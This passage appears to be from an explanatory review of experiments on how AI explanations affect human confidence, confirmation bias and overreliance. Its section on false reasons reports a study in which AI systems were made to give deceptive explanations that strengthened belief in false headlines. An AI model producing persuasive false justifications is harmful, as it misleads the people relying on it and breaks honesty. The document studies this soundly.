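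A reader who already thinks the review is negative can read "Disappointed that it's so short" as a complaint and move on. A reader who thinks it is positive has a motive to finish the phrase, and may notice that the reviewer wanted more of the film. Both see the same highlight, but their earlier beliefs affect how they interpret the words and how closely they check them.

### What explaining does to confidence

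Explanations seem to strengthen belief even in people with no side to defend. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after they had to explain or imagine it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an early example by Ross and colleagues. People read a psychiatric patient's case history and wrote an explanation of why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but they thought it was more likely after explaining it.

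Koehler argues that people have to treat a claim as true for a moment in order to explain it. They ask how well it would account for the facts, and while doing so they stop considering alternatives. This changes how they see the problem, what further information they look for and how they evaluate what they find, so one explanation can affect every stage at which confirmation bias arises. A simpler rival account is that people who have just thought of reasons for one outcome find those reasons easier to recall. Hirt and Markman point out that both accounts predict the same imbalance at the moment of judgment, so the basic result can't be used to choose between them.

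The people in these experiments wrote their own explanations, whereas an AI system supplies one ready-made. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, tested whether receiving an explanation is enough to strengthen a belief. They gave 130 people five claims, including that the Black Death subsided mostly because of quarantines. Half the people also read an explanation of each claim. The explanation for the plague claim was that people avoided the infected, stayed at home and, if they had money, escaped to the country. It included no evidence that these measures ended the plague. Average confidence across the five claims was 58.9% without explanations and 70.0% with them.

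In a second experiment, with 52 people, a named speaker made the claims in a dialogue. Explanations raised confidence in the claims from 51.0% to 61.7% and raised the speaker's perceived reliability from 45.0% to 58.4%. Perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90% of the effect on confidence. People gave both ratings together, so that figure doesn't establish which caused which. But when Tešić and Hahn later varied the speaker's reliability themselves, it affected confidence. Explanations also had a larger effect when the speaker was less reliable.

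It is sensible to treat a person's ability to explain something as evidence that they know about it. Someone who can explain how quarantine worked probably knows more about the plague than someone who can't. This inference is much weaker for a language model, which can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Readers who judge the model as they would a person will give it too much credit for its explanations.

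### What a highlight is worth

How much "disappointed" should count as evidence for a hypothesis depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that this ratio is greater than one. If the ratio is one, the evidence should not change the reader's belief, however well it fits the hypothesis.

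Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out 70% sure that the model relied on "disappointed", and that the only other possibility is "Iran". The system highlights "disappointed" 90% of the time when the model relied on it. It also highlights "disappointed" 80% of the time when the model relied on "Iran", because the developers trained it to mark the kind of words people give as reasons.

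In 100 such cases, the model relies on "disappointed" in 70, and that word is highlighted in 63 of them. The model relies on "Iran" in the other 30, but "disappointed" is still highlighted in 24 of them. The highlight therefore appears in 87 cases and is correct in 63, or 72%. A reader who sees it should become only about two percentage points more confident, up from 70%.

Now suppose she assumes that the system would highlight "disappointed" only 30% of the time if the model had relied on "Iran". She would expect nine misleading highlights instead of 24, and would therefore expect 63 out of 72 highlights, or 88%, to be accurate. Her arithmetic is correct, but she has used a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.9 divided by 0.3) when the true one is 1.125 (0.9 divided by 0.8).

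Repetition widens the gap. Suppose she sees the same highlight on five reviews that contain both words, the model relies on the same word each time, and the highlights are otherwise independent. She should now be 81% sure, but under her own assumption she becomes 99.8% sure. Wason's students were in much the same position after a run of "yes" answers.

The mistaken 30% is easy to arrive at. She would expect to see "disappointed" highlighted if the model had relied on that word, and if she stops there, she never asks what she would expect to see if it had relied on "Iran". She would have to think of "Iran" first, and the highlight gives her no reason to, especially if she already considered the review negative because of the word "disappointed".

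An odd-looking highlight can be more informative than a sensible one. If the system always marks one of the two words, it marks "Iran" 20% of the time when the model relied on "Iran" and 10% of the time when it relied on "disappointed". Seeing "Iran" marked should therefore raise the reader's belief that the model relied on "Iran" from 30% to 46%. Changing "Iran" to another country and rerunning the model could be more informative than either highlight, because the two hypotheses predict different results.

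### Was the reason true, and was the answer right?

All of this concerns whether the model used the reason it gave, not whether its answer was right. Even if the model did rely on "disappointed", it was wrong about a reviewer who wished the film were longer. The newsgroup classifier was usually right in testing, but for a bad reason.

A convincing reason is evidence that an answer is right only if it accompanies right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the AI is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and gives convincing reasons for 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Then 72 right answers and 17 wrong ones come with a convincing reason, so an answer with a convincing reason is right 81% of the time, barely more than the 80% a reader could have assumed without reading the reason. A reader who believes that only 30% of wrong answers come with a convincing reason will put the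 chance that the answer is right at 92%.

Agreement between the reader and the AI complicates this, because it is real evidence. Suppose the reader is right about 70% of reviews on her own, positive and negative reviews are equally common, and her mistakes are independent of the AI's. She and the AI are then both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so if both say "negative", she should be 90% sure before reading any explanation. The convincing reason should raise her confidence to 91%, but if she believes that wrong answers seldom come with one, it will raise it to 97%. So it isn't evidence of bias if people merely grow more confident when an AI agrees with them and explains itself, since the agreement alone may justify most of the increase.

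## Do people read AI explanations in favour of what they already think?

People can be justified in becoming more confident simply because an AI agrees with them. To test for confirmation bias, researchers therefore need to know what people believed beforehand, include a comparison group that saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and estimate how much an unbiased reader who started with the same belief would have revised it. An unbiased reader may still disagree with someone who started from a different view, but she gives an explanation the same weight whichever side it favours, unless she has a good reason to trust it less when it contradicts her.

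### Investors and their hunches

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) came closest to meeting these conditions, in two experiments. In the first, 607 people played an online investment game. In each round, a player could keep 10 units of money or invest them with a stranger. The player received 20 units if the stranger had chosen to repay, and lost the 10 if not. The strangers were real people who had made their choices in an earlier study. Players knew ten facts about each stranger, including how competitive, patient and agreeable that person was.

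Players made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. In this second stage, some players saw only the prediction, and others also saw LIME scores as a coloured bar for each fact. Players then decided alone again about the original ten borrowers, in a new order and without a reminder that they had seen them before. During the game, players did not learn how their investments had turned out.

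Bauer and colleagues inferred these players' beliefs, rather than asking about them, from how strongly each fact predicted a player's decisions to invest. The table shows how the explanations changed the weight that players gave to three of the facts, beyond any effect of the AI's predictions.

| | Players' first view | What the bars showed | While the bars were visible | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
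| Competitiveness | Counts against repayment | Strong influence against | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Counts towards repayment | Strong influence towards | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | The most important fact | Almost no influence | −44.7% | No significant change |

Players followed all three explanations while they could see them. Once the explanations were gone, they kept what they had learned when it matched their hunches, but returned to their old view of agreeableness. Players who had seen only predictions showed no significant lasting change.

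The explanations also cost players money. Before the AI appeared, both groups made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. In the middle stage, players with explanations did so 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for players with predictions alone, and the gap remained in the last stage (56.5% and 62.7%). Most of the loss came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, players with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players with predictions alone. Players had been wary of these borrowers from the start, although the most competitive borrowers repaid about as often as other borrowers (77.4% against 79.8%).

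An unbiased player would not have overruled a favourable prediction because of the competitiveness bar. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so a player who did this was counting the same fact twice.

It is less clear whether the players also favoured their earlier beliefs. The AI's explanation matched their hunches on two facts, but those facts also had the longest bars. The only evidence against their belief about agreeableness was a bar too short to attract much notice. Someone with no hunches might also have remembered the long bars and forgotten the short one. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment can't test for confirmation bias directly, and they designed the second one to do so.

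### Property experts and their prices

In the second experiment, 153 people from the German property industry, with an average of 13.8 years' experience, estimated asking prices per square metre for flats. The flats differed only in their city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and whether the district had a low, average or high share of Green voters.

This time, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. Experts used sliders to set how much each feature raised or lowered the price, from −€2,500 to +€2,500, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's predicted price, or with the prediction and SHAP scores in euros for the three features. Afterwards, they set the sliders again for the original flats, without help.

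Experts who had seen explanations moved their sliders by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who had seen only predictions and €166 for those who had no help. So the explanations changed what experts believed about the features, and predictions alone had almost no effect.

To find out whether experts learned more from agreeable explanations, Bauer and colleagues treated each later belief as a blend of the earlier belief and the explanation. In its simplest form,

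later belief = *a* × earlier belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

where *a* measures how firmly someone holds on to the earlier belief. They counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, for instance if both had a balcony raising the price. About half of the explanations were confirming by this definition. The table shows how far a later belief rose, in euros, for each extra euro in the explanation.

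| Expert's earlier belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Held with less confidence (below 4) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with more confidence (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Experts learned from explanations that contradicted their beliefs, but they learned about 50% more from explanations that confirmed them. The difference was small enough to be due to chance for beliefs they held less confidently, but for beliefs they held more confidently, a confirming explanation had three times the effect of a contradicting one.

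Bauer and colleagues take this contrast between the two confidence groups as further evidence of confirmation bias, which earlier research had found to be strongest for entrenched beliefs. But the evidence for the contrast is weak. The extra influence of confirming explanations was 0.30 in one group (standard error 0.09) and 0.11 in the other (standard error 0.08), a difference that could be due to chance. The more confident group also included only 222 judgments.

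Whether an explanation confirmed or contradicted an expert's view depended on what that expert already believed, so it was not randomly assigned. The analysis compares judgments made by the same person, so general differences in stubbornness between experts don't distort it. But an expert may still have had better grounds for some beliefs than for others.

### How far would an unbiased expert move?

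Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with her. That is true if she considers the system equally reliable in both cases. But an expert new to the system may judge its reliability partly by whether its figures make sense to her. She would then give more weight to explanations that agree with her, even if she were unbiased.

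Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert thinks a balcony adds €500, give or take €300 (one standard deviation). She expects a working system's figures to be off by about as much. She also thinks there is a one in five chance that the system is broken, in which case its figure could be anything from −€2,500 to +€2,500. If the system says +€800, which is a plausible figure for a working system, she should become 94% sure that it works. If it says −€400, she should be only 66% sure. When the system works, the best estimate is halfway between her figure and its own, so she should move 47% of the way towards the first figure and 33% of the way towards the second. These results are close to the 0.47 and 0.30 in the experiment, although the calculation assumes no bias.

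An expert who is more confident in her own figure, to within €150, should show a wider gap for the same reason. She should move 19% of the way towards +€800 but only 8% towards −€400. So the wide gap among confident experts isn't proof of bias either.

The better evidence of bias is how far confident experts moved when an explanation agreed with them. Someone who is surer of her own estimate has less to learn from another, so she should move less whether the explanation confirms or contradicts her view. In the experiment, confident experts moved less only when the explanation contradicted them. When it confirmed their view, they followed it as closely as less confident experts did (0.45). This suggests that some of them followed the explanation more closely than their confidence warranted because it agreed with them. The evidence is weak, because a 4 on a confidence scale may not mean that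 someone's estimate is more precise.

Whatever the cause, experts applied what they had learned to a market where it did not fit. In the last task, each of them priced one flat without help in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany whose housing market works quite differently. The AI's training data did not include Chemnitz.

| Average estimate per square metre | No help earlier | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
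|---|---|---|---|
| Few Green voters in the district | €4,752 | €5,141 | €3,140 |
| Many Green voters in the district | €5,231 | €4,600 | €6,092 |

In the explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne, a high share of Green voters added about €652 to the estimated price and a low share took off €613, a difference of €1,265. Experts who had seen these explanations priced districts with many and few Green voters almost €3,000 apart in Chemnitz, a much cheaper market. The evidence is firmer for districts with few Green voters than for those with many. Experts who had changed their minds most about Green voters accounted for most of the effect. This is overgeneralisation rather than confirmation bias, but it means that a belief strengthened by an explanation can affect decisions made without the AI. Bauer and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the accuracy of their price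 estimates.

### Finding fault with an unwelcome verdict

People can also favour their own views when they decide whether an argument contains a mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 American crowdworkers one picture, a short description of the situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, as far as the researchers could tell. In the rest, they had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

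Participants reported an error in 39.4% of the chains with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and so were people who trusted the system more (−0.45).

Park and colleagues say their findings do not show that agreeing with a verdict causes people to pay less attention to the reasoning. Finding errors could have reduced agreement instead. Participants answered the question about errors first, then said whether they agreed, and then whether they trusted the system, and someone who has just found a contradiction has a good reason to agree less with the conclusion. The planted errors may also have produced some of the correlation by themselves, since contradictions and inventions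 both raised error reports and lowered agreement.

A more useful comparison is in the paper's appendix. Each situation came in two versions, one with the human annotators' verdict and one with the opposite verdict. Participants saw one version at random, so finding an error can't have determined which verdict they saw. The verdict had a large effect on agreement. When the reasoning was sound, participants rated their agreement at 5.86 out of 7 for the annotators' verdict and 2.54 for the opposite one.

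| Share of people reporting an error | Annotators' verdict | Opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

People found more planted errors when most of them rejected the verdict, as confirmation bias would predict. But they also reported more errors in reasoning that had no planted errors. Subtracting these false alarms from the errors found leaves 51 points for contradictions under the annotators' verdict and 55 under the opposite one. For missing steps, the figures are 27 and 21. An unwelcome verdict therefore seems to have made people more likely to object without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

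An unbiased reader might do the same. If she is fairly sure that a conclusion is wrong, she can infer that the argument for it probably contains a mistake, even if she can't find it. Some of the 27% may have been right, because the reasoning behind a bad verdict could contain a flaw that the researchers missed.

Readers also miss errors for reasons other than agreement. When Park and colleagues made the wording more confident, with phrases such as "without doubt", reports of errors fell from 47.0% to 40.5%, but agreement and trust hardly changed. Six AI models, which had no stake in the verdict, also did worst on missing steps when asked the same question about errors, catching between 30% and 68% of them.

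The experiment is an incomplete test of confirmation bias. Participants never gave their own moral view before they saw the AI's. They also all saw reasoning with the verdict, so we can't tell how much they would have agreed with the verdict alone.

### Advice that agrees with a diagnosis

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) did ask people for their own answers first, and they randomised whether the AI agreed. Their 81 participants read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard an AI recommend a diagnosis, with two or three sentences linking it to the symptoms. Of the eight recommendations each person heard, four confirmed their first choice and four contradicted it. Participants then chose a diagnosis and rated their confidence again.

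| | AI confirmed the first choice | AI contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Participants gave up their own diagnosis nearly half the time, so they do not seem to have been strongly attached to it. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues accept that deference to the AI could explain these changes, and they base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence. They argue that an unbiased person would lose about as much confidence after a contradiction as they gained after a confirmation.

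This leaves out the possibility that people switch to the AI's answer. Suppose someone thinks diagnosis A is 60% likely and B and C are 20% likely each. She believes that the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If it names A, she should become 88% sure of A. If it names B, she should switch to B and be 54% sure of it. Her confidence in her chosen diagnosis rises by about 28 points in the first case and falls by only 6 in the second, even though she treated both recommendations the same way.

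People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction are harder to explain this way. If the same person had started out 80% sure of A, with B and C at 10% each, she should keep A after hearing the AI name B, but her confidence should drop to 59%. A confirmation would have raised it only to 95%, so a contradiction should change her confidence more than a confirmation would. Yet participants who kept their diagnosis lost just 0.36 points on average, much less than people gained from a confirmation. This may be confirmation bias. But people may also have kept their diagnosis mostly when they thought little of the AI's advice, and then neither agreement nor disagreement would have changed their confidence much.

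The experiment was set up mainly to compare two AI voices, one that sounded human, with audible breaths and hesitations, and one that sounded flat and mechanical. Listeners rated the human-sounding voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but the researchers found no sign that it changed how people responded when the AI agreed with them. The results are precise enough to make a large effect on confidence unlikely, but too imprecise to say the same about changes of diagnosis, because only four people's choices out of 324 changed after a confirmation.

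Every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment measures the effect of agreeing advice as a whole, not of the explanation alone. The same is true of two studies of professionals that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe. In one, mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis, then rated an AI's recommendation as more trustworthy if it matched their diagnosis. In the other, by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in tissue. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, which the researchers call "false confirmation". Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect.

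A pathologist who becomes more confident when an AI's estimate matches her own isn't necessarily biased, unless she has reason to think the same features of the tissue misled them both. She can't easily tell whether this happened if she doesn't know how the AI reached its estimate.

### When one AI makes the same mistake

Agreement had its largest effect among quiz players. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with AI systems they had drafted. For part of each game, a team agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

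The teams used this help well. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. In 998 cases, a team's first answer was wrong and at least one AI gave the right answer, and the team missed the right answer in only 3.9% of them. But in 31 of these cases, one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team while the other was right. Teams missed the right answer in 64.5% of those 31 cases, compared with 2.0% of the other 967, so the 31 cases account for about half of all the misses. Among the 31, teams that had been confident in their first answer missed the right one in 17 of 21 cases, and unsure teams in 3 of 10.

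Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but keeping an answer that one of two AIs shares is a sensible rule, and the 31 cases are the ones in which it failed. In at least 183 other cases in the same data, the team was right and exactly one AI agreed with it. Across both groups, a team that always kept its answer would have been right at least 85% of the time. An unbiased team would therefore also have missed many of the 31, unless the confidence scores or explanations gave it a reason to change its answer.

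Teams were also more likely to abandon a correct answer when neither AI agreed with it. They switched to a wrong answer in 12.9% of 62 such cases, compared with 0.5% of the 604 cases in which at least one AI agreed.

The tournaments can't isolate the effect of explanations, because the teams saw each AI's answer, score and explanation together. Explanations don't seem to have been the main influence, though. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they had a real choice and revised their answer. Teams took an answer that both AIs agreed on in 55.0% of those cases, used their own knowledge in 33.9%, and relied on an explanation in 4.4%.

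In one recorded game, an AI called Magicarp gave the same answer as the players, with 95% confidence. The other AI gave a different answer with 80% confidence, but its explanation cited the wording of the question. After the players read both explanations, one of them reported trusting the second AI's citation more. The players changed their answer, and the new one was right.

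## Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

In the quiz tournament, one team read two explanations and changed to the right answer, but one game is little evidence of what explanations usually do. To measure the average effect, researchers show some people an AI's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations, then compare how often each group accepts the right answers and the wrong ones.

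An explanation could make an AI's answer more convincing, which would lead people to accept both right and wrong answers more often. It could also give people something to check, which would help them reject wrong answers. Most experiments have used one-sided explanations, and many of these gave people little to check.

### Early experiments

Explanations looked helpful in several early studies because the AI was better at the task than the people it advised. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) collects examples. In a nutrition study, people were right 46% of the time on their own, the AI 75% of the time, and people with the AI's help 74% of the time. In a house-price study, people's estimates were off by an average of $331,000, the AI's by $200,000 and the assisted estimates by $232,000. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved results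 like these, and people would have done better still by copying it every time.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Some crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. Each group had about 100 people. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Another group also saw a reason for the answer, either highlighted words in the review or, for the test questions, a short argument written by a person. After each review or question, participants learned whether they had been right.

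Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people scored 89% without highlights and 88% with them. But for beer reviews and test questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Book reviews were the exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people with highlights did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

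Participants' comments suggest that few used the explanations to check the AI's decisions. About 17% of participants in the review tasks said they did, compared with 2% in the law-school task, where checking an argument took about as much thought as answering the question. Among those who mentioned using the highlights, roughly three in ten said the highlights helped them read faster.

An explanation can also increase overreliance without persuading anyone, by drawing people's attention away from the case itself. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people. Everyone received the same predictions, but the researchers varied how many features the model used and whether people could see how it calculated its predictions. People who could see how a model with few features worked were better at predicting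 its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Seeing how the model worked also made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations had smaller effects in other early studies. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues found that an AI's predictions made people more accurate on a task with two possible answers, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved accuracy further, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023).

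### Clinicians and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether medical experts notice a bad reason for a diagnosis. In the experiment, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Heat maps on the chest X-rays could have revealed the bias, because they marked regions irrelevant to the diagnosis.

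Without the AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A normal model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps as explanations. A biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The heat maps may have slightly reduced the harm from the biased model, but the difference of about two points was well within the range of chance. The explanations did very little to prevent overreliance in this experiment, though they didn't cause it.

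In a smaller experiment, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, most of the benefit also came from the prediction. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The second increase was small enough that it could be due to chance. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong.

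Explanations can also look helpful when a test includes no wrong answers. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that participants received only correct advice. Explanations that made people accept all advice, right or wrong, would therefore have scored just as well.

### When a chatbot gives reasons

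Language models usually give reasons without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these reasons on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from an AI called Theta, which gave the answer alone or added an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Theta was right half the time, but participants weren't told this. Kim and colleagues got the explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

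| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw no explanation, because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions often seemed more likely than the right ones.

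Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, but without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by only 4.6. In a sample this size, the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. People who saw explanations also made slightly more correct decisions. Mishra and colleagues found a similar result in their used-car experiment.

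The evidence of harm is clearer when people had sources to check. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, more than it raised acceptance of right ones. At these rates, adding an explanation would reduce the number of correct decisions if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time, and increase it if the AI were right more often.

When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, adding an explanation also raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. The share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. Outside the experiment, a follow-up question might have exposed the mistake, so counting only accepted answers may understate the harm.

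Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. More careful people may be more likely to click, so reading the sources may not explain all of the difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, while chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't support their answers or don't exist.

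Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers included facts that contradicted the answer. For example, Theta wrongly answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Because only three questions had contradictory explanations, something else about those questions may account for part of the difference.

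In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. After reading the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra length was almost equally likely to accompany a right answer or a wrong one, which means its likelihood ratio was close to 1.

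### False reasons and empty ones

A model that had been told which answer to defend wrote the explanations for Theta's wrong answers, and people could use the same method to mislead others on purpose. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then change their ratings. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some people saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason written by GPT-3.

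| | False headlines called true | True headlines called false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone on belief | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the deception considerably stronger, but the verdict alone produced most of the effect. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected. People who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

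When the AI argued that a false headline was true, its explanation was less persuasive if the stated reason, even if correct, would not have shown the headline to be true. Such gaps in logic made no significant difference when the AI argued that a true headline was false.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison wasn't in their pre-registered plan, and the difference may simply reflect how much room the ratings had to move. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point if the AI agrees, but three if the AI calls it false. The larger change therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people find deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones.

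The experiment shows the effect of deceptive explanations at their best, since the researchers generated several for each statement and selected from them. They may have missed some errors when checking. One of the paper's examples, from a separate set of trivia statements, labels the claim that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although black boxes are bright orange. This may be a mistake only in the illustration, and it doesn't affect the results for news headlines.

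People are sometimes swayed by an explanation with hardly any content. In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, someone asked to use a photocopier ahead of other people. More of them agreed when the request included "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, since that is what a photocopier is for. Psychologists call such reasons placebic. Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a recommender system in 2019 and found that they increased trust almost as much as real ones, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

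The recommender study measured trust rather than reliance, so it doesn't show that people accepted more bad recommendations. In the photocopier experiment, an empty reason no longer helped when the person asking wanted to make many copies. People seem to have considered the reason more carefully when agreeing meant a longer wait.

### How closely do people read explanations?

If even an empty reason can work, people may be responding to the presence of an explanation without reading it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found this by accident while studying trust. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw an AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the option that went against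 both the data and the AI.

Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% failed this one. Some may have read the instruction and decided not to give an answer they knew was wrong. But people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases, so many of them probably never saw the instruction.

They were not simply rushing, since people who decided in under two seconds were right at least as often as people who took longer. In every trial with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice, and Spillner and colleagues suspect that people saw no reason to read further. Across the whole study, people spent 54% as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Explanations are therefore least useful when the person and the AI have made the same mistake.

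When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer in 48% of cases where it was right and 34% of cases where it was wrong, so they could only somewhat tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students.

Each of the 283 participants in this analysis saw either no explanation, highlights in the student's data, a bar chart or a paragraph of text. The chart and the text had much larger effects than the highlights, although all three conveyed the same kind of information. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 4.9 times as high with a chart as with no explanation, and 6.5 times as high with text. Both estimates are very imprecise (the range for text is 2.0 to 21.7), and the groups who saw charts or text took part in a later round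 with a different AI, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

The results for text also depended on experience. Among people who had never used AI, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so text made them follow the AI almost indiscriminately. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. These are subgroups of only 74 people, but they suggest that an average can combine readers who evaluate an explanation with readers who just accept it.

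### When an explanation makes checking cheap

People can reasonably choose not to read an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they expect to gain from it. They can do the task themselves, use the explanation to check the AI's answer, or accept the answer without checking. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

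Suppose an AI is wrong about one maze in five, and a person earns 50 cents for each correct solution. A check that caught every mistake and led to the right answer would be worth an average of 10 cents per maze. If the person earned only one cent per solution, the check would be worth a fifth of a cent, which would justify almost no effort. If the mazes were easy enough to solve at a glance, the person could catch the mistakes without an explanation.

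To test their account, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people choose which of four exits a maze led to, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Some people saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake. Others got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which was much harder to follow.

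The estimates below appear to be in log odds, so the last column converts them to percentages, assuming people accepted half of the wrong answers before each change.

| Change | Effect on acceptance of wrong answers (95% interval) | If acceptance was 50% before |
|---|---|---|
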